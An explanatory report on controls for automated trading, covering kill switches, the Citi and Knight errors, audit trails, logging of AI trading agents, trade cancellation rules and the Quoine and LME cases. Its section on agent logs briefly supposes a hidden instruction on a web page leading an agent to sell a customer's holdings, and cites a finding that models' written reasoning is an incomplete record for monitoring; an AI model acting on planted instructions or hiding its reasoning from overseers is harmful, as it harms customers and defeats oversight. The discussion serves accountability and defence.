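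While a firm is trading, both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk team must monitor it. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average rate, the unwanted positions would have grown by $12 million in that time, before anyone had read the alert. Monitoring can limit the damage from a fast program, but firms have to rely on automatic blocks for the first few seconds.

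Firms also need people who can use the kill switch. The European Commission requires firms to employ enough staff who understand the algorithms and to give risk and compliance staff the authority to challenge traders. Compliance staff must always be able to reach someone with access to the kill switch.

Firms must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it, and someone chosen by senior management must approve its release. They must then limit how many securities and venues it can trade and the size of its orders and positions. Once a year, they must test whether their systems can cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months. They must also record who made and who approved each significant change. These rules would have made Knight's release more orderly, but Knight might still have missed the server, because the mistake came in copying the code, after most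 testing takes place.

#### When the exchange has to step in

A firm may be unable to cancel its own orders, so *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have a kill switch too. A venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks because a technical problem prevents it from deleting them itself, when the order book contains duplicates sent by mistake, and when the venue or a regulator has suspended the member. The venue must also limit how many orders each member can send per second.

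Mizuho was in the first situation in 2005, but the fault was in the exchange's software, so a second cancel button connected to that software might have failed too. The European rule also requires venues to publish their cancellation policies, including how members can dispute a cancellation, so members can contest a stop as well as request one.

### Blocks and warnings at Citigroup

Citi's London business had many of these controls on 2 May 2022, when a trader there entered a $444 billion basket instead of one worth $58 million. The outcome depended largely on which controls were hard blocks and which the trader could dismiss. The FCA lists the main limits in the order-entry system and the changes Citi made within two weeks.

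| What the limit applied to | Level on 2 May 2022 | Could the trader dismiss it? | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one order | $2 billion | No | Cut to $250 million |
| Shares in one order | 200 million | No | None listed |
| Value of one order, lower limit | $50 million | Yes | None listed |
| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | Yes | Hard block added at $4 billion |
| Order size compared with the stock's average daily volume | 30 per cent | Yes | Hard block added at 95 per cent |

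The hard limits were far too loose for this desk's work. The average order in the basket the trader meant to sell was about $166,000, so the $2 billion limit was some 12,000 times larger. Even the average mistaken order, at $1.27 billion, was under the limit. The hard blocks cancelled 58 of the 349 orders, and the other 291 could go ahead once the trader dismissed the warnings.

A second window, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. This figure was correct, unlike the one that had misled the trader earlier, but the trader clicked "OK".

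Traders had reasons to take these warnings lightly. The Prudential Regulation Authority reported that after a smaller error in November 2020, a trader on the same desk explained that the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. Citi's internal auditors had found that year that managers on the European share desks did not monitor how often traders overrode soft blocks, so Citi had little way of knowing that its warnings had become routine.

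Monitoring by staff also failed. The team that normally monitored the desk's algorithms was on leave and had handed over at 08:48, eight minutes before the mistaken order, to the execution desk, which usually looked after orders from outside clients. The independent risk team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team saw only a small part of the problem. The team emailed the execution desk late, got no reply, and did not follow up until four hours later.

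Citi lost $48 million. Its algorithm spread the sales over the day, so the bank lost about $3.5 million a minute, roughly a third of Knight's rate. A faster algorithm could have sold much more before 09:10.

According to the FCA, either a hard limit on the value of the basket or the 95 per cent limit on order size would have prevented the incident. That is right for a $444 billion mistake. But the $4 billion basket limit that Citi then introduced is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell, and it would not catch a mistaken basket of $1.4 billion, the amount that Citi actually sold. A limit of $100 million would catch more errors but would also stop large trades that clients want.

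Warnings therefore still have a use for orders that are unusual but sometimes genuine. The European Commission's regulation lets a firm send an order that its controls have blocked if the risk team verifies it and a designated person authorises it. The exception applies only to that trade. Someone who did not type the order is more likely to ask why a hedge is worth billions, and having to telephone someone makes it harder to click through an override. These checks delay the order, which matters most when markets are moving fast.

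Hard blocks can also fail. In January 2021 Citi switched off a check in its order router because another system already performed it, and a software bug also disabled the router's check for duplicate orders. In May, Citi began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for the same share. The exchange noticed the problem at 14:27, and Citi stopped the orders by 14:45, after sending 1,066,493. Sending that many at that rate would take about half an hour, so the orders had probably started about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed. Citi's monitoring staff received no alert because the disabled check should have triggered it.

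The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that traders on another desk had changed the maximum size on an automatic quoting system without the required approval. They made about 985 changes in 14 months, including 31 that raised the limit. A limit fails its purpose if the traders it restricts can raise it, just as it would if a broker's customers could raise theirs.

European regulators reviewed pre-trade controls across the industry in 2024 to follow up on the flash crash in Nordic shares that coincided with Citi's error. Most firms had the controls but applied them differently and not always robustly, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). ESMA's briefing is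 guidance for supervisors and does not bind firms.

ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if a program chose an order's price, size or timing, even when a person approves each order, so a firm can't escape the rules by adding an approval step. ESMA also recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after retraining its machine-learning components or changing its kill switch. A series of small adjustments can add up to a significant change that nobody has tested. A firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

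### Why the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT

The SEC's rule does not cover ordinary futures, which the CFTC regulates. In December 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which it revised in November 2016. The proposal would have placed duties directly on firms that traded by algorithm and required some that traded only with their own money to register. The first version would also have let the CFTC inspect a firm's source code without a subpoena, which many traders saw as a threat to their trade secrets.

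On 25 June 2020, the CFTC's commissioners voted three to two to withdraw proposed Regulation AT and four to one to propose three general principles in its place, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT* (2020). The principles apply to exchanges. As Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) summarise them, an exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruption from electronic trading, run its own pre-trade controls on all electronic orders, and promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. The CFTC adopted the principles that December.

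Opponents of Regulation AT argued that it was too prescriptive, that firms, brokers and exchanges would duplicate one another's checks, and that the benefits did not justify the cost. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) records these objections and adds that the original plan relied on assumptions about how risky automated trading was compared with other electronic trading. A person can also send a disastrous order through a screen, as Citi's trader later did, and the new principles cover such orders. General principles also adapt more easily as technology changes. The industry had some influence on the result. FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) notes that the new proposal drew on extensive discussions with members of FIA, the futures industry's trade body.

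Critics doubted that the principles added anything. A statement in the Federal Register (2020) noted that exchanges already had a general duty to maintain controls against market disruption, and called inaction "a luxury that we can ill-afford". Mayer Brown's *CFTC Proposes New Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (2020) reports that Commissioner Rostin Behnam, who voted against the principles, asked whether they differed materially from the existing position. He also objected that the proposal left key terms undefined.

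The SEC puts the main duty on the broker, while the CFTC relies on the exchange, a contrast drawn by Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal; Proposes Principles-Based Electronic Trading Risk Framework* (2020). Shares trade on many venues at once, and each venue sees only the orders that reach it, so Knight could have added up its total position but no single exchange could. Relying on the exchange is more reasonable for futures, because a contract usually trades on one exchange, which sees all the orders in it. Even then, the exchange cannot see what a firm holds elsewhere or what its trader intended. Withdrawing Regulation AT saved firms from overlapping rules, but a second, overlapping check at the right point would have helped at both Knight and Citi.

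### India's rules for retail algorithms

The American and European rules grew out of trading by professional firms. India has written rules for members of the public who trade by algorithm. Many Indian brokers let customers connect their own programs, or programs sold by outside companies, directly to their accounts. This could make it hard for the exchange to tell which orders came from a program, or which program sent them.

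In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued a circular called *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*. It requires every algorithmic order to carry an identifier from the exchange, and requires exchanges to be able to use a kill switch on orders from a particular algorithm. If hundreds of customers at different brokers run the same faulty algorithm, the exchange can stop its orders without blocking the customers' other trades or their brokers. After delays, SEBI set 1 April 2026 as the date for full compliance.

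SEBI requires companies that supply algorithms to the public to register with the exchanges and work through a broker, which remains responsible for handling customers' complaints. If customers cannot see how an algorithm works, its supplier must also register as a research analyst, keep a report explaining the strategy, and register the algorithm again if the logic changes. This last requirement is awkward to apply to trading agents built on language models, because their reasoning varies from one request to the next and may change when the developer updates the model.

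Customers who write their own programs must register them only if the programs send more than ten orders a second, a threshold the exchanges set. This keeps the rules light for hobbyists while covering programs that could flood an exchange with messages, as Knight's did. But order speed is a poor guide to how much a customer can lose. An AI agent that misreads an instruction and sells a family's savings in a single order stays far below the threshold, so only the customer or the broker's limits on price and value can stop it.

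## Audit trails from the 2010 flash crash to AI agents

Limits and kill switches work while an order is live. Afterwards, anyone who wants to fix the fault or claim compensation has to find out what the program did and on whose behalf. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets others work this out. After the flash crash of May 2010, American regulators took nearly five months to reconstruct the trading, partly because they had no single audit trail covering the whole market.

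### How regulators traced orders before

For decades the SEC collected trading records by sending brokers questionnaires on blue paper. Electronic "blue sheets" replaced the paper in the late 1980s, but they list only completed trades. They omit orders that a firm routed, changed or cancelled, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Those orders were in other records, including one audit trail for shares, another for options and the exchanges' own files. To follow an order between files, an investigator had to convert both to the same format and match them on a shared field, but some files had no suitable field in common.

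The SEC proposed a single audit trail on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash, according to its page on *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan for the system in 2016. The exchanges reported that the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) was complete in July 2024. The CAT covers shares and options but not futures, so it would record only part of the trading in a crash like 2010's, in which the heaviest early selling was in E-mini futures.

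### What the Consolidated Audit Trail records

Brokers and exchanges must report each event in the life of an order.

| Event | Main contents of the record |
|---|---|
| A broker receives or creates an order | Codes for the customer and the broker, the time, and the terms (security, buy or sell, size, price, type of order) |
| A firm sends the order on | Sender, receiver, time and terms |
| Someone changes or cancels it | Time, new terms, and who gave the instruction |
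| It trades | Time, price, size, venue, and whether the firm acted for itself or a customer |

Suppose a customer sends Broker A an order for 1,000 shares, and A gives it the number A-17. A passes it to Broker B, which numbers it B-902 and sends 600 shares to one exchange and 400 to another. FINRA CAT, which operates the Consolidated Audit Trail, matches A's report of sending the order with B's report of receiving it, then matches B's reports with those of the two exchanges. It gives every event in the chain the same CAT-Order-ID, so a regulator can retrieve them all at once. If one firm reports a wrong order number, the chain breaks there until the firm corrects it.

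Firms must report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade. Regulators can see the raw records by 8 a.m. on the second day and the corrected, linked ones by 8 a.m. on the sixth. The CAT can therefore help investigate past trading but cannot help stop a runaway program.

Each customer has a code that stays the same across brokers. A regulator can use it to follow one person's trading through several accounts without knowing who the person is. To get a name, the regulator has to ask a broker, which has ten business days to answer.

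Customers cannot use the CAT to support their own claims. The SEC notes that its rules restrict the data to regulators and exclude private litigants. A customer who disputes an order has to get the evidence from the broker, which may be the opposing party.

### Cost and privacy

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million. ThinkAdvisor reported that SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the costs had "ballooned beyond belief".

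Most of the overrun seems to come from data volume. The original plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT received 154 trillion in 2024. Divided by that 2024 volume, the 2025 budget comes to about $1.60 per million records, compared with the $3.80 implied by the forecast. Options quotes grew especially fast, from a median of 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

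Brokers also blame the way the exchanges run the system. Under the funding plan the SEC approved in March 2026, brokers pay two-thirds of the fees but have no vote on the committee in charge. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from the securities industry's trade body, SIFMA, attributes the overruns to flawed funding and governance.

The SEC has cut the audit trail's costs mainly by accepting slower links and shorter storage. Until September 2025, the operator had to provide provisional links by 9 p.m. on the day after trading. The SEC's *Reducing the Operating Costs of the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) let the operator provide only the final links, then due on the fifth day, unless a regulator asks for them sooner. The operator also no longer has to routinely rebuild whole orders when records arrive late. The same order let the exchanges delete data after five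 years instead of six, and in 2026 the SEC reduced that to three. The audit trail's 2026 budget is about $156 million.

Regulators can still ask for quick links after a crash, so the slower timetable seems a reasonable saving. The three-year limit is riskier because disputes can last much longer. Mizuho's case against the Tokyo Stock Exchange took more than seven years from the error to the appeal ruling. An American regulator revisiting an incident that old would have to rely on whatever records the firms had kept.

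The privacy objection comes mainly from the American Securities Association, a brokers' trade group. It argued that collecting investors' personal details violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that the association's president, Chris Iacovella, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information".

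The SEC has largely given way on personal details. It let the exchanges stop collecting social security numbers in 2020 and most investors' names, addresses and years of birth in 2025, and made both changes permanent in January 2026. The association still wanted more, and in July 2026 it cited a leak of SEC case files as proof that personal data remained at risk. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls* (Randall, 2026) reports this and describes calls to remove retail investors' identifiers as well.

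The SEC defends the CAT as the only source that shows orders across all the markets. Investigators use it to find spoofing, in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel to mislead others. Blue sheets cannot reveal this because the misleading orders never trade. Investigators can spot the pattern from codes without names, and a regulator can ask for the name once it has something to investigate. Removing the codes too would make it much harder to catch someone who spreads the orders across several brokers.

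On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT from the exchanges and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting substantially the same information, according to Randall. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment.

### European order records and clocks

The European Union has no single database of orders like the US Consolidated Audit Trail. Trading venues keep order records for five years and give them to national regulators on request. Investment firms report their completed trades by the next working day.

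The European records have two fields that are useful for automated trading. One identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and the other identifies the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out. Humans are identified by a personal code and algorithms by a code the firm chooses. In a case like Citi's, the first field would identify the trader and the second the algorithm that sold the shares in portions.

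But the first field applies only when the firm trades for itself or manages a client's money under a mandate. If a customer's own AI agent picks a share and sends the order through an ordinary brokerage account, the firm leaves the field empty because it did not make the decision.

Regulators also need firms' clocks to agree so that they can put records from different firms in order. EU limits set in 2017 allow a high-frequency trader's clock to differ from standard time by at most 100 microseconds (millionths of a second). The limit is one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for trades arranged by voice. The SEC's November proposal would allow 50 milliseconds for most clocks and one second for those used only for manual orders, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

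With a 50-millisecond limit on clock error, two brokers' clocks could be 100 milliseconds apart if one ran fast and the other slow. A program that sends 1,000 orders a second could send 100 in that time, and the time stamps alone would not show which of them came before another broker's order. Under the EU's strictest limit, the two clocks could differ by at most 200 microseconds, which is less than the gap between two of the program's orders.

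### What these records miss when an AI agent trades

A CAT record begins when a broker receives or creates an order, so it leaves out the customer's instruction to the agent, what the agent read and the steps it took before the order. It therefore doesn't show whether the agent understood the customer.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls a related problem the "attribution gap". An agent's request can have a valid password and pass every check even though nobody can trace it to a task that a person approved. The paper cites a 2026 industry survey in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

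The paper also argues that a system that blocks bad actions still needs to keep records, because without an explanation of what it blocked, nobody can tell a correct refusal from a mistaken one. The same applies to orders that went through, so a right to an explanation is of little use if nobody kept the evidence.

### A log for a disputed order

Suppose a customer owns 4,000 shares of a European fund, priced at $10 each. Over the weekend the fund merges every four shares into one, leaving the customer with 1,000 shares at $40. On Monday the customer asks an agent supplied by the broker to sell a quarter of the holding. The agent sells all 1,000 shares, for $40,000 instead of $10,000. By the time the customer notices, the price has risen to $44, so buying back the 750 extra shares costs $3,000 more than they sold for.

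A useful log of the sale would contain the following fields, based on the paper's list and FINRA's suggestion to track model versions.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 10:02:11, customer: "Sell a quarter of my Europe fund" | What did the customer ask for? |
| Permissions | Agent may sell funds in this account, up to $50,000 an order without approval, until Friday | Could the agent place this order? |
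| Model version | Exact release of the model, and the broker's standing instructions to it | Which system decided, and had it changed since testing? |
| Content read | Broker's account tool returned "4,000 shares"; agent opened no web pages | What did the agent have to go on, and could a stranger have planted an instruction? |
| Tool call | 10:02:19, sell 1,000 shares at the market price | What exactly did the agent send? |
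| Control decision | Order passed the $50,000 limit; customer's approval not needed | Which check or person let it through? |
| Result | 1,000 shares sold at $40, with the broker's order number | What happened, and which market record matches? |

The log shows that the agent calculated a quarter of 4,000 correctly. The broker's account tool did not yet reflect the merger, so the customer has a good argument that the broker should pay.

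Other entries would suggest that someone else was responsible, though the CAT would show the same sale of 1,000 shares in every case. If the tool had returned 1,000 shares, the mistake would be the model's, and the parties would dispute who is responsible for the model. If the agent had opened a web page containing a hidden instruction to sell everything, investigators would look for whoever wrote it and ask why the agent could act on it. If the customer had typed "Sell my Europe fund", there would be little to dispute.

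The log therefore has to contain what the tool returned, not a summary the agent wrote afterwards. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of why it acted.

This example is easier than many real cases because one broker runs the agent, the account tool and the order system. If the customer brings an agent from another company, that company has the instruction and the model version, while the broker has the order. *Authorization Architectures* finds that joining logs from different organisations remains unsolved. The CAT's method of linking orders suggests a partial answer. The agent could give each task a number and send that number with the order, and both companies could record it.

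A full log also has the CAT's privacy problem, since it may record a customer's finances, messages and reading. The paper suggests encrypting sensitive fields, restricting who can read them, and keeping full detail only for risky actions, which would clearly include selling a large part of someone's savings.

### How hash-chaining exposes later changes

In the example, the broker keeps the log that may prove it owes the customer $3,000. After the complaint, a dishonest employee could change "4,000 shares" to "1,000 shares" to make the error look like the model's. An attacker who took over an agent might also erase the evidence.

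Hash-chaining makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different code, and with a good function nobody can find a second text that gives the same code. In a hash chain, each code depends on the new entry and on the code before it:

- code 1 = hash(entry 1)
- code 2 = hash(code 1 + entry 2)
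- code 3 = hash(code 2 + entry 3)

If the employee edits entry 2, it no longer matches code 2. The employee can calculate a new code 2, but then code 3 is wrong, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every code and produce a chain with no visible fault.

Somebody else therefore has to hold a code from before the change. The broker could send each customer the latest code every evening, or post it in a public register. A rewritten log would then give a different code for that evening. One short code covers every earlier entry, so the customer does not have to store or see the log until there is a dispute.

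This shows only that the log has not changed since the broker sent out the code. It does not show that the entries were true when the system wrote them, or that the system recorded everything the agent did. The employee could also alter an entry on Monday afternoon, before the broker sends out Monday's code. It is safer if separate software writes the log as events happen and the agent cannot edit it.

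Digital signatures have a similar limit. A signature can prove that the holder of a key approved a task, but a customer who signs "sell a quarter of my Europe fund" has not shown that they meant to sell 1,000 shares. *Authorization Architectures* calls this the "intent gap" and says that more cryptography cannot close it. The paper instead suggests asking a person to approve important actions, or proving formally that an action falls within the original instruction.

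### Who has to keep an agent's log

The EU AI Act requires record-keeping only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their life, so that others can trace what they did. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The Act sets out what the logs must achieve but doesn't prescribe a design, so hash-chaining is optional.

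The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not trading shares. An agent that only trades for a retail customer would therefore usually fall outside these duties, even if it could sell everything the customer owned.

In the United States, FINRA's *GenAI* warns that an agent's many steps can make its results hard to trace or explain. It suggests that brokers consider storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used and when, and tracking what agents do. Although these are suggestions, FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping still apply to firms that use AI. A broker that followed the suggestions could still be unable to settle the dispute over the European fund if its log left out the share count that the account tool returned.

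## Cancelling completed trades on exchanges

A complete log can prove that a trade was a mistake, but it can't undo the trade. Until the trade settles, the exchange may be able to cancel it or change its price. Either remedy leaves the other party worse off, and that party may have traded in good faith, so exchanges set strict conditions and short deadlines.

### American rules on clearly erroneous trades

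IEX's Clearly Erroneous Rule is typical of American stock exchanges. Only a member of the exchange, usually a broker, may ask it to cancel a trade, so a customer whose AI agent has made a bad trade must first persuade the broker to act. The broker must write to the exchange within 30 minutes of the trade, explaining why it was an error. The exchange then notifies the other party to the trade. An official usually rules within half an hour of the request, and no later than the start of trading the next morning.

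The rule covers an obvious error in a trade's price, its size or the security traded. In practice, the official mainly checks whether the price differs by at least a threshold amount from a reference price, normally the price of the last sale before the disputed trade.

| Reference price or type of event | Before 9:30 a.m. and after 4 p.m. | During the day, for securities without price bands |
|---|---|---|
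| Up to $25 | 20 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Above $25 and up to $50 | 10 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Above $50 | 6 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30 per cent | 30 per cent |

Suppose a share last traded at $40, which is the reference price. At 6 p.m., when there are few buyers, a customer's agent mistakenly sells 500 shares at $37 and 500 at $35. The threshold is 10 per cent below the reference price, or $36, so the exchange would normally cancel the sales at $35 and leave those at $37 in place. The customer would get 500 shares back and return the $17,500 received for them, but would lose $1,500 on the other 500.

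For half an hour after the broker's deadline, the exchange may still consider cancelling sales whose price differed from the reference price by more than three times the threshold, which here means sales below $28. Exchange officials can also cancel trades on their own initiative, but otherwise a customer who discovers the sales in the morning is too late to have them cancelled.

Because the thresholds depend on price, the rule gives little help when an order is the wrong size. For example, an agent that sells 1,000 shares when the customer wanted to sell 250 has made a serious error, even if it sold them at the market price.

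Since 2022, exchanges have also largely stopped reviewing trades made during the day in shares that have limit up-limit down bands. If the agent in the example had sold at 2 p.m., a 5 per cent band would have blocked sales below $38, and the customer could not have asked for a review of sales at $38. Nasdaq argued in the Federal Register (2022) that blocking a bad trade protects investors better than cancelling it later, and that traders need to know that a trade inside the band will stand. Exchanges still review trades if the bands were not working, if a technical fault allowed a trade outside them or during a halt, or if the reference price was wrong, as can happen with a newly listed share.

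Exchanges plan to extend trading overnight from 6 December 2026. The SEC approved temporary price bands for those hours in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). According to the Federal Register, the "clearly erroneous" rules will also apply in Nasdaq's night session.

Either broker can appeal within 30 minutes of hearing the ruling. At IEX, the chief regulatory officer or a deputy hears the appeal with representatives of two member firms that have no connection to the parties. They usually decide the same day, and a broker whose appeal fails pays $500. The two sides can still take their dispute to arbitration.

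Parties cannot appeal, however, when several exchanges jointly rule on so many trades that the market needs "immediate finality". FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* also bars appeals against joint decisions. The right to contest a cancellation is therefore weakest in the events that affect the most people.

### The 60 per cent cut-off in the flash crash

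After the market closed on 6 May 2010, the exchanges and FINRA chose a cut-off and cancelled trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 p.m. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities but left many more trades in place at badly depressed prices.

For a share that traded at $40 at 2:40 p.m., the cut-off for cancelling a sale was $16. A customer who sold at $15.90 got the shares back, while one who sold at $16.10 was left with a loss of $23.90 a share, even though the two sales might have been a second apart and caused by the same market fault.

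The cut-off also hurt some buyers. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of these shares at $15 and resold them at $38 a few minutes later, for an apparent profit of $23,000. The exchange cancelled the purchase but not the resale, so the trader now owed 1,000 shares. If the trader had to buy them at $39, the profit would become a loss of $1,000.

When automated systems shut themselves down during the crash, firms had to decide whether to go back into the market. FOW reports that the chance of trades being cancelled was one factor in their decision. The prospect of cancellation can therefore drive away buyers who would stop prices falling.

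In June 2010 Nasdaq proposed a separate rule for events involving twenty or more securities (Federal Register, 2010). That September the SEC approved changes that gave exchanges less discretion to depart from fixed standards. The threshold for such events is now 30 per cent, which would have put the cut-off for the $40 share at $28. A seller at $28.10 would still get no relief, but a buyer can bid above the cut-off and be fairly sure of keeping the shares. Some uncertainty remains because the exchanges choose the time of the reference prices after the event.

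The 30 per cent threshold is also why most of Knight Capital's unwanted trades in 2012 were not cancelled. Few of the stocks involved had moved by even 10 per cent.

### Quoine v B2C2

Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, reversed a set of trades in 2017 even though they were irreversible under its own terms (*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020).

Quoine did about 98 per cent of the market-making on its own exchange, continually offering to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. A program set its prices using those on other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which could no longer retrieve those prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Staff received no warning because the alert was switched off.

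Over the next six days, other traders used up most of the remaining orders. On the night of 19 April, so few were left that Quoine's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The software bought ether for them at the best price on offer, without checking that they could pay. One of them, Pulsar, had about 13.5 bitcoin, but the software spent about 3,000 bitcoin on its behalf.

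The best price on offer came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders to use. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, compared with the roughly 12 bitcoin it would have received at the going rate.

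At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine lost on the contract by four judges to one. It relied on a risk notice on its website, which warned that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that posting the notice was not enough to make it part of the contract, because users had no reason to think that their terms had changed. The notice would not have covered these trades anyway, since B2C2's program was meant to produce those prices. The judges refused to read the notice as a general power to cancel any trade that Quoine found unreasonable.

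The judge thought it would be too harsh to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much by the trial. B2C2 was left with a claim for damages instead.

#### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Quoine also argued that its two customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side did not know of the mistake but should have, and acted unconscionably. But nobody on either side knew about these trades until they were over, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

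The majority chose the programmer's knowledge. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so its offers followed from what Boonen had written. The court asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and had set that price to exploit the mistake. It also counted anything that Boonen, or anyone else running the program, learned before the trades. Otherwise a firm could discover a fault on an exchange and leave its program running to profit from it.

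Boonen included the fallback price mainly to keep the program working and to protect B2C2 in unusual market conditions. He had reduced it from 50 bitcoin. He thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price, had not considered in detail how it might happen, and learned of Quoine's fault only afterwards. The majority therefore found that he had neither known of the mistake nor tried to exploit it.

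The majority added that the customers' mistake did not justify cancelling the trades. They had assumed that Quoine's exchange would work properly, but that was not a term of their contracts with B2C2. The judges compared this to an 1871 English case in which a buyer wrongly believed that some oats were old. The buyer had to take the oats unless their age was part of the bargain.

#### The dissent

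Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought that the majority had asked programmers for almost impossible foresight. A programmer can rarely know in advance that every trade at a certain price will be a mistake, because that depends on market conditions at the time of the trade. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. The trades were priced at 250 times the going rate, with no unusual news, so any trader would have seen an error, and B2C2 did see one the next morning.

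Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords." In his view, people who use them do not agree to be bound by an obvious malfunction. He thought Quoine's carelessness mattered, but not enough to justify a windfall for B2C2, and that the same problem could arise if a mouse ate through a cable.

The majority replied that the traders had chosen to let programs make their contracts and had kept no right to check the results. A court that asked what they would have agreed to in person would give them a last look they had not bargained for.

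Mance would also have refused to undo a trade once an outsider had relied on it in good faith. That limit could make the remedy rare in fast markets. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, although nobody argued that those sales should prevent the reversal.

#### When no one programmed the price

The majority's reasoning depends on tracing an offer back to something a person wrote, which is often impossible with an AI agent built on a language model. Suppose a customer tells an agent to "make money trading ether", and the agent detects that an exchange has run out of orders and responds by offering ether at 10 bitcoin. Neither the model's developer nor the firm that built the agent set a fallback price, and the customer was asleep when the agent made the offer.

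If the court looked only for a person who knew of the mistake, it would probably find none, and the trade would stand. The customer would then be better off than a programmer who had deliberately written the same strategy. The position changes if the customer wakes up, sees that the agent is profiting from a broken exchange and leaves it running, because the majority's test covers people who run a program as well as those who write it.

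A case is harder if the agent writes "this price must be an error" in its log just before it trades. A court would have to decide whether to treat that entry as the customer's knowledge. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop, especially for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own", but neither judge's approach settles this question.

Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents because it requires only the price, the state of the market and the likely reaction of a reasonable trader. It works well when a price is 250 times too high, but reasonable traders would disagree about one that is 15 per cent too high. A fixed threshold like the American one would settle such cases more quickly and predictably.

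### The nickel trades of 8 March 2022

Unlike Quoine, the London Metal Exchange (LME), where producers and investors trade contracts in industrial metals, had the written power to cancel trades. On 8 March 2022 the price of nickel doubled within hours to more than $100,000 a tonne, according to Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*. The LME suspended trading at 08:15 and cancelled every nickel trade made earlier that morning. The cancelled trades were worth about $12 billion, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *London Metal Exchange wins High Court ruling over cancelled nickel trades*.

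The LME was mainly concerned about how the price would affect its members, whether or not anyone had entered an order by mistake. When a futures price moves against a trader, the clearing house demands cash to cover the loss. Companies that had sold nickel expecting its price to fall, including the Chinese producer Tsingshan, faced very large bills. The LME feared that demands for almost $20 billion would make several members default.

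Cancelling the trades removed much of that danger at the expense of those who had sold at the high prices. Stephenson Harwood records that the hedge fund Elliott put its lost profits at $456 million. The trading firm Jane Street claimed about $15 million, according to City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* (2024).

Both lost in the High Court in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2023). Elliott appealed and lost again on 7 October 2024. According to City AM, the Court of Appeal held that the law required the LME to have the power to cancel trades after an extreme price movement over a short period.

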